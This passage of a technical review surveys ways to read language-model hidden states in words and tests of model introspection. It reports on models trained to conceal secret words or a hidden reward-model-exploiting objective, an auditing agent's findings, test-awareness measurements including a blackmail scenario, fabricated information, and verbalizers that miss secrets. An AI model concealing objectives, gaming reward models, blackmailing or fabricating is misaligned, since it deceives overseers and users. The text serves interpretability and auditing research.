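| "Right or up" | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the hidden state along with the description. The reconstructor has to remove the noise:

noisy copy = a·h + b·ε

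where ε is random noise and a² + b² = 1. Suppose the true hidden state is (1, 0), the noise is 0.6 times as strong as the signal, and the noisy copy, divided by a, happens to be (0.55, 0.5). Without a description, right and up are almost equally likely. The best estimate is then about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out up, so the best estimate becomes about (0.91, 0), with an error of less than 0.01. The description now makes a measurable difference.

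How much a description can help depends on the amount of noise. An almost clean copy gives the hidden state away without any description, and with pure noise the task is the same as before. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the errors over a range of noise levels:

R = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

where R is the reward, E stands for the average over random noise, ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and λ = log(a²/b²) runs from −8 (almost all noise) to 8 (almost none). In the example, "horizontal" earns about 0.69 more than an uninformative description on average. This is the natural logarithm of 2, the amount of information gained by ruling out half of the possibilities.

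Lek and colleagues compared Flow-NLA with their own NLAs trained on the standard reward:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B | Apertus-v1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion risk, standard | 83.7% | 77.8% | 81.3% |
| Assertion risk, Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 60.8% | 72.8% |
| Classification accuracy, standard | 79.7% | 84.2% | 77.5% |
| Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Writing defects, standard | 1.63 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
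| Writing defects, Flow-NLA | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA mostly prevented training from increasing assertion risk, which stayed near or below its level after the warm start. Even in the best case, about three in five claims lacked support.

The blind spot in squared error may not have caused the extra false claims. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward also favors any wording that helps predict the hidden state, whether true or false. They also scored Flow-NLA's descriptions with a running average of recent reconstructors, while the standard recipe uses only the latest one. Part of the improvement may come from this change.

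Flow-NLA's reward never involves the source text, so the text could support its descriptions better only if the verbalizer conveyed the hidden state more accurately or made safer claims. Safer claims alone would probably have lowered the classification accuracy of a reader who sees only the description, but that accuracy hardly changed. The improved support is therefore indirect evidence that the descriptions came to describe the hidden states more accurately, at least for information that comes from the text.

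### Rewarding true claims

A more direct approach is to reward true claims and penalize false ones. Bazzani and Mossing did this for an NLA for Qwen3-8B that reads hidden states from 28 layers and a summary of the hidden states of earlier tokens. After 500 rounds of normal training, they added 50 rounds in which Claude Opus 4.8 scored each description from 1 to 9. Opus checked claims about the text against the text, and claims about what would follow against four sampled continuations. The reward became

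reward = reconstruction reward + 0.0213 · (s − 5) / 4

where s is the score from Opus. A score of 9 adds 0.0213 and a score of 1 subtracts as much. Bazzani and Mossing chose this size so that the new term would account for about half of the variation in the reward.

The short phase substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the text. Most other test results hardly changed, but the NLA became worse at reporting concepts the researchers had added to the hidden states.

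They had first tried rewarding factual accuracy throughout training, which made the descriptions vague. One source text announced an event for students of Korean, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The standard NLA described an event involving UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA with the longer factuality training described an academic event involving Korean language or culture in a "likely university setting". The short phase raised vagueness only from 3.2 to 3.6, as rated by Opus.

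Much of this comes from the scoring instructions, which required Opus to penalize invented details heavily and give vague statements almost no credit. If the verbalizer can't identify the university a text is about, naming one will usually lower its score, while writing "a university" won't. With enough training, it learns to use the vaguer description in such cases.

The vague descriptions, which Bazzani and Mossing regard as a failure, are one only if the hidden state encoded something more specific. If it encoded Cornell, "a university" leaves out information that a better verbalizer could have reported. If it encoded only some American university, "a university" is the better description and "UC Berkeley" is made up. The accuracy scores can't distinguish these cases.

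A reward based on the text can also teach the verbalizer to guess. Most texts that mention broccoli are presumably about green broccoli, so a verbalizer that always reports green will usually get credit, whatever the hidden state contains. BALOR has the opposite risk, since it tends to favor unusual answers. If the subject model has misread the text, a text-based reward will also penalize a faithful description of that mistake.

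The drop in reports of added concepts fits this concern. An added concept is present in the hidden state but absent from the text, so training a verbalizer to agree with the text favors leaving the concept out. Factuality rewards make descriptions more accurate about the text but may sometimes make them less accurate about the hidden state. The rewards don't directly improve claims about the model's inner state, because Opus was instructed to ignore anything it couldn't check.

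### Rebuilding the text first

When a verbalizer directly answers a question about a hidden state, a reader can't tell whether a wrong answer comes from misreading the state or from a faulty inference. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates the two steps with a method called AVPO (Activation Verbalization through Preference Optimization). One model rebuilds the source text from the hidden state without being given any question. A second model then answers questions from the rebuilt text alone.

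The first model learns in two stages. It practices reproducing texts of up to 64 tokens from the hidden state of the last token. Then it writes eight versions of each text, and preference training teaches it to favor the better ones. The score for each version is

R = 0.35 G + 0.35 D + 0.30 A

where G measures whether a model can answer a question about the gist from the rebuilt text, D does the same for a detail, and A measures how well the names and numbers match the original.

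Zhao and colleagues ran the main alternatives on the same data, each at its best layer. One of them, UAV (Universal Activation Verbalizer), translates a hidden state into input for another model, which then answers questions directly. The table gives the average of the gist and detail scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.027 | 0.017 |
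| SelfIE | 0.120 | 0.044 |
| Activation oracle | 0.423 | 0.496 |
| LatentQA | 0.475 | 0.516 |
| UAV | 0.492 | 0.433 |
| AVPO before preference training | 0.389 | 0.411 |
| AVPO after preference training | 0.624 | 0.638 |

The AVPO scores come from Qwen3-4B, which is smaller than either subject model. The two methods without training almost completely failed at this task, which allowed only one hidden state and one layer.

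The comparison is biased toward AVPO because Qwen3-32B provided the rewards for its preference training and also scored the final results, while the other methods weren't trained on that model's judgments. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-4B reading its own hidden states, one round of preference training raised the detail score from 0.335 to 0.403. But the score for matching names and numbers, which doesn't depend on a language model's judgment, went from 0.232 to 0.228.

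Preference training also made the rebuilt texts longer and more repetitive. For Llama, the share of texts in which at least half of the short word sequences were repeats rose from 1.5% to 36.6%. A longer text gives the second model more chances to find something that answers the question.

The most striking result comes from 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, a kind of text absent from the training data. Here Llama read its own hidden states:

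| | Name invented | Name right | Age right within two years | Sex right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV, oracle and LatentQA | 87–99% | 1–9% | 32–39% | 99–100% |
| AVPO before preference training | 6% | 0% | 49% | 96% |
| AVPO after four rounds | 10% | 3% | 27% | 70% |
| Guessing without any description | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

AVPO almost never recovered the name either, but it rarely invented one. This was already true before preference training, so the two-step design is probably the reason. A verbalizer trained to answer every question will produce a name when asked for one, but a model that reads a rebuilt text containing no name can answer that there is none.

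Preference training made AVPO worse at recovering some other facts. The other methods show that the hidden states encoded the patient's sex, and AVPO initially recovered it in 96% of cases, but after four rounds of training it did no better than chance. The rewards rarely involved such facts, so the training did little to preserve them.

AVPO only reconstructs the text, so even a perfect reconstruction of the Dallas sentence would leave out Texas. The first model can also fill gaps with likely words, such as rebuilding "a purple broccoli" as "a green broccoli". But a reader can inspect the rebuilt text to find which step introduced the error.

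### Changing the subject model

Dingeto's method, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), leaves the verbalizer's training as it is and trains the subject model to store chosen information in a readable form. During training, small linear classifiers try to read this information from a hidden state, and their errors count toward the model's own loss:

loss = language-modeling loss + w · classifier loss

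where w sets how much the second part matters. The subject model can reduce the total by keeping the information where a simple classifier can find it.

Dingeto first tested RECAP on the template stories in which standard training had produced private codes. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. An NLA for a normally trained model described Mia at the market with a mirror, and the rebuild still scored 0.94 out of 1. An NLA for a model trained with RECAP correctly named the forest and the compass. In all five RECAP runs, the private codes disappeared and nearly every claim about the chosen information was true.

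The NLA's descriptions still included made-up events from later in the story, which the hidden state couldn't contain. But changing these claims barely affected the reconstruction, so an auditor could identify them as unfounded.

The improvement was smaller in Pythia-160M, a model already trained on ordinary text. Dingeto continued its training so that a hidden state would encode which of 64 common words had appeared recently. When a new verbalizer named one of these words, it was right 44% to 46% of the time, compared with 6% when the model was trained without RECAP. A probe that found as many of the words was right about 80% of the time.

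Here, the probe shows that the hidden states contained the information, so many of the verbalizer's errors came from failing to read it. RECAP can therefore make descriptions more accurate about both the hidden state and the text, but it does this by changing the hidden state. It also gives auditors a way to check the claims. The probe's AUC for ranking the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones was 0.965 with RECAP and 0.823 without it.

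The loss of language ability in the model was too small to distinguish from zero for 64 words but noticeable for 512. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers, but using them at every tenth step preserved most of it.

RECAP also requires developers to choose in advance a list of words that should be readable. For words not on the list, RECAP didn't make the probe any better at catching false claims, and developers can't list a motive they don't know about. The model may also make little use of the stored information, since replacing the hidden state that held it barely changed the model's behavior.

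## Do descriptions change when researchers plant or alter what is encoded?

When a description doesn't match the source text, the comparison can't show whether the verbalizer misread the hidden state or reported something the text doesn't mention. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by controlling what the hidden states contain. They can train a model to hint at a particular word, add a concept's vector to its hidden states, or change the situation it faces. They then know at least one thing the descriptions should mention, and can check whether the descriptions change when it does.

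### What a match proves

If a researcher trains a model to hint at the word "moon" and the verbalizer then mentions the moon, this is only weak evidence that the description reflects the hidden states, because the verbalizer may mention the moon often anyway. A better test is to train several copies of the model on different words, give them all the same text, and describe their hidden states with the same verbalizer. If each copy's descriptions name that copy's word, the difference must have come from the hidden states, since nothing else changed.

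Such a result means the verbalizer didn't copy the word from the source prompt or guess it from its own knowledge. But it confirms only one word of the description, and it doesn't show that the subject model uses the information. If the description omits the planted information, either the verbalizer failed to report it or that particular hidden state didn't contain it, as may have happened with the invented biographies in PersonaQA.

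### Secret words

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran this comparison on the four open models for which Anthropic released NLAs. They used three copies of each model, each trained to hint at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without writing it. The NLAs had been trained to describe only the original models. The prompts asked for the secret word but contained none of the three.

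The table covers the tokens of the prompt and the chat formatting, which were identical for all three copies. It shows how often the descriptions named the copy's own word or one of the other two:

| Subject model | Own word | Another copy's word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.5% | 0.3% |

There is no reason to expect every hidden state to encode the secret word, so even accurate descriptions could mention it at a low rate. An auditor who read the descriptions of all tokens in a transcript, including the model's reply, would find the word about 13 to 15 times on average.

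At one token of a prompt given to Gemma-3-12B, the NLA described moon trivia for the first copy, word associations with "ship" for the second, and snow and ice vocabulary for the third. The text contained no trivia or word lists, so a check against it would mark these claims as false. Yet the words "moon", "ship" and "snow" almost certainly came from the hidden states. Some claims that fail such checks may therefore contain real information mixed with an invented setting.

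How well activation oracles do at this task depends on which hidden states they receive. The oracle that Karvonen and colleagues trained for Gemma-2-9B scored 21% when given the hidden states of the whole prompt. It did noticeably better when given only the hidden state of the token that opens the model's reply. With the same change, an oracle trained only on LatentQA's questions improved from 4.4% to 21.6%. Hidden states from halfway through the model worked better than those from three quarters of the way through, but the opposite was true for the later Qwen3.6-27B oracle.

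### Where the word can be read

Bazzani and Mossing studied how layer and position affect NLAs, using 20 copies of Qwen3-8B with different secret words. The NLA described the hidden state of the token that opens the reply. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the description and guessed three words, and the trial counted as a success if one of them was right.

For six of the words, including "snow" and "moon", the NLA revealed the secret more reliably from an early layer's hidden state than from layer 24's, even though it had learned to describe only layer 24. Later layers may transform the word or add other information that takes up space in the description. An NLA trained to read layers 8 to 35 together did better on these six.

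The descriptions mentioned the word far more often at the token that opens the reply than anywhere else. Averaging the hidden states of several neighboring tokens would let long transcripts be described with less compute, but here it diluted the signal, and the descriptions recovered the word less and less often as more tokens were averaged.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* found a different pattern. It subtracted the original model's hidden state from the secret-keeping copy's at the same token and gave the difference to the NLA. With neutral prompts, the descriptions were most likely to name the word at tokens before the user's message, and the tokens that open the reply were the least informative. Perhaps the model was not preparing a hint at that point, since the prompts had nothing to do with the game. The results may also differ because the two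 experiments used different models and gave the NLAs different kinds of vectors.

The same work measured how often the NLAs' descriptions of each copy included the other copies' words. Most words appeared much more often in descriptions of their own copy. The exceptions were "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song", which appeared frequently in descriptions of every copy. Without this control, the high scores for these two words would have looked like successes.

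The researchers then trained the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B further, rewarding it for naming the secret. For seven words left out of this training, the share of descriptions with the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while the other copies' words mostly appeared in less than 2% of descriptions. The original NLA had therefore missed information that a verbalizer could learn to report. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%, and the NLA still didn't name words that it had almost never named before.

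### An oracle that overlooks the secret

Training a verbalizer on the hidden states of the model being audited can make it worse at naming that model's secret. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested this on copies of Qwen3-8B that each hinted at one of five secret words. A verbalizer trained on the original model's hidden states named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for one trained on a copy with a different secret and 35% for one trained on a copy with the same secret.

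The 94% overstates how well oracles read hidden secrets, because some of the hidden states came from replies in which the model gave clues. An oracle could recover those clues and infer the secret from them. But all three oracles had access to the same clues, so the clues don't explain why the third did so badly.

The information seems to have reached the third oracle but not its answer. A probe on the oracle's hidden states could still distinguish the five words. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the effect of the oracle's training from layers 18 to 23, the right word became more likely again. A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the secret because it left a trace in every training example but never helped answer a question. If so, training a verbalizer on a suspect model could make the verbalizer miss what an auditor wants to find.

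### Injected concepts

Training a model to keep a secret may change its hidden states in many ways. Concept injection is more direct, because researchers choose the vector they add:

h′ = h + α · m · v

where v is the concept's vector with length 1, m is the median length of the hidden states at that layer, and α sets the strength.

Bazzani and Mossing took 58 concepts, adapted from an experiment that asked a model to notice injected concepts itself, and computed a vector for each from 64 pairs of contrasting passages. They added each vector to every token's hidden state at layer 12 while Qwen3-8B read 48 random web documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether the NLA's descriptions were noticeably about the concept.

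The NLA named the concepts increasingly often through most of its training. It also named them more reliably when given a hidden state from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24. By layer 24, the model has processed the injected vector for twelve more layers, so the concept may have weakened or changed form. A layer-24 description that omits the concept is therefore not necessarily an error by the verbalizer.

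The test shows that a verbalizer can report something its source text doesn't suggest. But in the standard setting α was 1, so the injected vector was about as long as a typical hidden state. A detail such as the color of a purple broccoli probably makes up a much smaller part of a hidden state.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

Researchers can also edit a description and see whether the edit changes what the model does. Šekrst and Geld call a description faithful when it correctly describes the role a hidden state plays in producing the output. They argue that an intervention can confirm or refute that a description is faithful.

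Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a rhyming couplet. The prompt gave the first line, in which a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and the model typically ended the second line with "rabbit". Earlier work had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 represents possible rhymes before it starts the second line. The NLA's description of the hidden state at the line break after "grab it" mentioned a rabbit, although the word hadn't appeared yet.

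The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, "habit" to "house", and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor R and added the difference to the model's hidden state at the line break:

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

Subtracting one rebuild from the other cancels the errors they share. It also preserves any information the description omitted, because the edit is added to the original hidden state rather than replacing it.

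At a strength of 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Still, the steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as one about a mouse "in a house of a cat". Replacing the hidden state entirely with one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect in Opus 4.6. In Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA read the layer where the earlier work had located the plan.

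This is limited evidence that the original description was right. The edited description contains the word "mouse", so the vector may make the model more likely to write "mouse" even if the hidden state never contained a plan to write "rabbit".

### From "reward" to "penalty"

A second experiment avoids this weakness. A system prompt, which gives the model its general instructions, contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The user then asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number, such as 42, without mentioning the reward. When the researchers left out the system prompt, the model always gave an odd number.

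The NLA's descriptions mentioned that even numbers earn a reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited them to mention a penalty instead and built a vector in the same way, averaging over five descriptions. They added it at a single token, the bracket that closes the formula. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and it always answered with a number.

This is stronger evidence because the edit contains neither an odd number nor an instruction to choose one. A vector that only promoted the words of the edit would make the model write "penalty", not 37. To change the answer, the vector had to affect information that the model uses when choosing a number, and the description had identified that information correctly.

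The vector may not have convinced the model that even numbers carry a penalty, though. Opus 4.6 gives odd numbers by default, so weakening the information about the reward would have been enough to produce an odd answer. One could test this by starting with a formula that penalizes even numbers and changing "penalty" to "reward". If the edit only weakened the information, the answer would stay odd, so a switch to even numbers would show that it had reversed the information. The original effect also depends on the size of the reward and on details of how the researchers run the model, and they couldn't reproduce the initial behavior through Anthropic's public interface.

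Editing a description can also steer a model, even when the description is poor. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, trained an NLA for Qwen3-1.7B and used it to describe the model's hidden states at 35 places in one chain of thought where the model was about to start a paragraph with a word like "Wait". Vitenko replaced the last paragraph of each description with a fixed text about continuing the calculation, rebuilt hidden states from the original and edited descriptions, and averaged the differences to get a single vector. Adding this vector at paragraph breaks shortened the model's output on a set of grade-school math problems by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points.

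Yet this NLA rebuilt hidden states from chains of thought badly, with an FVE of 0.304. One of its descriptions quoted a sentence that the model hadn't written, although the meaning was close. Vitenko acknowledges not testing whether the descriptions were needed. Texts written by hand, without looking at any hidden state, might have produced an equally effective vector. The rabbit and reward experiments would benefit from the same control. Their successful steering shows that the reconstructor turned the edit into a useful vector, but it is less clear how much the verbalizer contributed.

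### Does the model take the scenario for a test?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often descriptions indicate that Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested. They had no planted fact to check the descriptions against, so they changed the situation in three ways that should strengthen or weaken that suspicion.

For each transcript, the researchers described the hidden states of 50 random tokens from the model's responses. A language model graded the descriptions, and the transcript was flagged if any of them indicated awareness of a test. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the grader agreed with them on 97%.

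The researchers first compared real use with 16 sets of tests, seven about safety and nine about capabilities. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the company's coding tool, the method flagged two (4%), both conversations about designing tests. The researchers took 4% as an approximate noise floor. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 test sets, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. But two cases out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result just above 5% would be weak evidence of a difference from real use.

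In the second comparison, the researchers added a vector to the model's hidden states. They had computed it from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a similar prompt that didn't. Adding the vector raised the rate on all six test sets, and subtracting it lowered the rate on all six, including sets where the model never mentioned a test.

In the third, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven test sets to make them more realistic. A chemistry exam question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

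The steering result is the most informative of the three because the researchers knew what they had added. The steering was in effect a concept injection, and it shows that the descriptions respond to information in the hidden states about tests. Šekrst and Geld's objection about artificial-looking prompts could still apply to the other two comparisons. Even the steering result doesn't show that the model believes it is being tested, since a hidden state can represent the idea of a test without the model holding that belief.

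The method also missed test awareness that the model stated openly. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. This was the only test set where Opus 4.6 openly mentioned being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and the descriptions indicated awareness less often than the model's own words did. This appears to be mainly because 50 tokens sampled at random from a response of several thousand usually miss the passage where the model mentions the test. But even descriptions of tokens right next to that passage didn't mention a test.

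Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the measure isn't calibrated. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to a test, and the choice of 50 tokens is arbitrary. If false alarms occurred independently at each token, a method that flags 4% of ordinary transcripts with 50 tokens would flag about 34% with 500. They recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

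### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In the most elaborate test, the planted information was a motive. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. They first had it read made-up documents about a nonexistent Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of all reward models, including a preference for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of answers that advise people to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

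Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 various tools and asked it to find the cause of the model's strange behavior. The agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew it was exploiting flaws in reward models. With an NLA, the agent could do this without access to training data. In a typical success, it got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders had features for individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but didn't reliably help.

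The agent did not find significantly more strange behaviors with the NLA. The NLA also did not help when the agent could search only the collection containing the made-up documents, because a search for "reward model" found the documents almost immediately.

The documents about the Oxford study weren't in the NLA's training data, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the suspect model, which had been trained on them. It could have recognized a recipe with chocolate and then produced the study from memory. That may not matter to an auditor, who would still learn the cause. But the result is weaker evidence that the verbalizer read the motive from a hidden state than the secret-word tests are, because in those tests the verbalizer had never learned the secret. Starting the NLA from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help to separate the two explanations.

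Differences between layers provide some evidence that the verbalizer reads the hidden states rather than relying only on its memory. The successful NLA described hidden states from just before the middle of the model. NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but never connected them with reward models. A verbalizer that relied only on its memory should have made the connection at either layer, unless the later hidden states were worse at triggering that memory. Earlier research had found features for reward-model bias near the middle but not in later layers.

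This is a serious limitation for auditors. Anthropic's main NLAs read their models two thirds of the way through, so the usual choice of layer would have missed the root cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose the earlier layer because previous work on this model had located the relevant feature there. Someone investigating an unfamiliar model has no such work to rely on when choosing a layer.

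### Planted and natural signals

Success with planted information may not carry over to information that a model acquires in ordinary training. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that planted words can be easy to find. It groups similar hidden states from 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained on a secret word, and looks for groups that appear only after that training. It then lists the tokens whose vectors are most similar to each group's average. For 17 of the 21 models, at least one group had the secret word among its top four tokens. The method needed no verbalizer, but it did use the original model for comparison and 500 transcripts of the guessing game per model.

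In the models from *Verbalizing Activation Differences*, the secrets also left traces in hidden states before the user had written anything. Training on a narrow task seems to affect hidden states whatever the text is about, whereas a passing suspicion or a plan for one answer would presumably appear in only a few. Karvonen and colleagues warn that realistic training changes a model in many more ways than the narrow training in their tests. To make the secrets less obvious, they used models whose training data was 90% ordinary conversation.

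Planting can also make hidden states harder for the verbalizer to describe, because it moves them away from those the verbalizer was trained to describe. For the 20 secret-keeping copies of Llama-3.3-70B, the NLA's FVE on prompts about the game was 0.24 to 0.39 lower than for the original model. For the other three models, FVE changed little or improved.

Even when researchers plant a tendency in a model, it seems to be harder to describe than a word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences* tested three versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained to give bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. An agent that read the NLA's descriptions averaged 2.67 out of 5 for identifying what the training had changed. It averaged 3.18 with an activation oracle and 1.80 when it could only question the models. The NLA's descriptions tended to open with labels such as "blog-style article" and mention the subject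 of the advice only in passing, so the agent often mistook the labels for the main finding.

Bazzani and Mossing tested a more natural signal using 62 office tasks that Qwen3-8B couldn't complete because necessary information was missing. They kept the cases where the model made up the information and didn't admit it. Nobody had trained the model to make things up, but the researchers still knew that the information was false. Some descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the hidden states reflected the fabrication. For transcripts without fabrication, only about 1% of descriptions wrongly indicated it. But the results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use this test to compare NLAs.

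## Does a model report its hidden states when it is simply asked?

Inserting a hidden state into a prompt requires access to the model's internals, but anyone can ask a model about itself, and developers do too. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's welfare assessments have models rate their own sentiment on a numerical scale. But models are trained on many human descriptions of inner life, so they can produce similar ones whether or not anything in their hidden states corresponds to them.

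Researchers check such answers by injecting concepts into the hidden states, as they did when testing verbalizers. Here they ask the model itself whether it detects anything, without using a verbalizer.

### An injected thought

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran this test on nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. It has four steps:

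1. Compute a vector for a word such as "bread". This is the hidden state just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread", minus the average of the same hidden state for other words.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its mind and does so on some trials. Then ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
3. Add the vector to the hidden states at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply. In control trials, add nothing.
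4. Have another model judge whether the reply reports a thought and names the right concept.

In one example, the vector came from text in capital letters. Opus 4.1 immediately reported what seemed to be an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. Across 50 randomly chosen words, it detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. That rate is probably a little too high, because it is for the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and the best injection strength. The production models reported no injected thoughts in 100 control trials, so their false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%.

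The result also depends on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injecting a concept raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had detected it.

### Four criteria

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective awareness if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy. The description is true.
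- Grounding. The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer is right, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training.
- Internality. The influence doesn't pass through the model's own output. A model that has already written three sentences about bread could infer from them that bread is on its mind.
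- Metacognitive representation. The model registers that it is in the state before reporting it. If an injection makes the word "love" more likely, the model may complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without having registered anything.

The successful trials are good evidence for accuracy and grounding, because the researcher chose the concept and the model reported no injected thought when the concept was absent. They also support internality, since the model reported a thought before it had written anything about the concept. Lindsey doesn't directly demonstrate the fourth criterion. The argument for it is that answering "yes" doesn't just put the concept "bread" into words, so the model must have done something more with the injected state.

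In another experiment, Lindsey forced Opus 4.1 to answer a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked only whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey added the vector for "bread" to the hidden states from before the answer, the model more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. Adding the vector to the hidden states from after the answer had no similar effect.

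The model's account of its intentions therefore depended on its earlier hidden states, but it was false because the model hadn't chosen the word. An answer can thus reflect what a hidden state encodes and still be wrong about what happened.

### The right answer by the wrong route

*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes a general problem with such experiments. An intervention can change both the internal state and the report without the report depending on the state. For example, adding a vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to talk about bread, and it may mention bread for this reason alone when asked for its thoughts.

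The part of the test where the model names the concept is especially open to this objection. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) tests Mamba-3 and Nemotron, two models that use an alternative to the standard transformer design. The evaluators wrote the start of each answer, up to "The thought is about the word", so the models did not have to detect the injection. The injected concept was then the most likely next word for 49 of 101 concepts in Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 in Nemotron.

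A model's report that it noticed an injection is harder to dismiss as a direct effect of the injected vector. Morris and Plunkett argue that a vector for capital letters is unrelated to the idea of having received an injection, so it should not directly cause a model to report one. They later added a note that even this part of the test may not rule out a direct effect. Injections might also make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this with unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and the injections didn't increase the number of "yes" answers.

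Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and stranger questions on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At one setting where Qwen often detected injections, in 29% of trials it also reported feeling as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported injections into another model as often as into itself.

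Some of the apparent detection is therefore a tendency to agree with odd suggestions during an injection. At other layers, Qwen reported injections into itself more often than it agreed to any of these suggestions, and Lederman and Mahowald regard that difference as real detection.

### "Apple"

In the same experiment, the models detected injections more often than they identified the injected concept. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%, with no false alarms in 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. But neither model named the right concept in more than 14% at any layer.

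Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The models tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things, rather than the related things they should have named if they had partly recognized the concept, such as another food for "bread". They seem to have fallen back on a default, much as a model does when it calls a purple broccoli green.

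Models may also name the right concept largely because the injection directly affects their output. Qwen named the right concept much less often when Lederman and Mahowald stopped injecting before it began its reply. Some of Lindsey's results also suggest this. When Lindsey reversed the direction of the vectors, which left them with no obvious meaning, the models reported an injected thought about as often as with the original vectors, and said it was about things like "mirror" or "Pennsylvania".

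### Injected, or just strange?

A model may also detect an anomaly without being able to tell whether the anomaly is in its hidden states or in the text. To test this, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its hidden states unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B often reported an injection in these trials too.

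That first version allowed only two answers, an injection or nothing, so a model that had noticed the strange instruction couldn't report it correctly. Singh and colleagues then added a third option, manipulation of the text. Llama performed close to chance and mostly chose "injection", while Gemma mostly chose "nothing". Qwen2.5-72B had barely reacted to either kind of manipulation in the first version and couldn't tell them apart in the second.

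The Claude models may do better. In another of Lindsey's experiments, they could often repeat a sentence correctly and name an unrelated concept that Lindsey injected while they read it. But Lindsey asked for the sentence and the concept separately, which is easier than working out where an anomaly came from. Outside researchers can't run the three-way test on these models because they have no access to the hidden states.

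Singh and colleagues found a similar weakness in a different test of introspection. Other researchers had shown models example sentences with labels calculated from the models' own hidden states, and the models could then label new sentences correctly. This success may not show that the models monitored those states, because a probe given only the words' starting vectors, from before the first layer, did about as well. When the labels came from an arbitrary direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B did little better than always choosing the more common label. This control is demanding, though, because a model might be able to monitor meaningful directions but not arbitrary ones.

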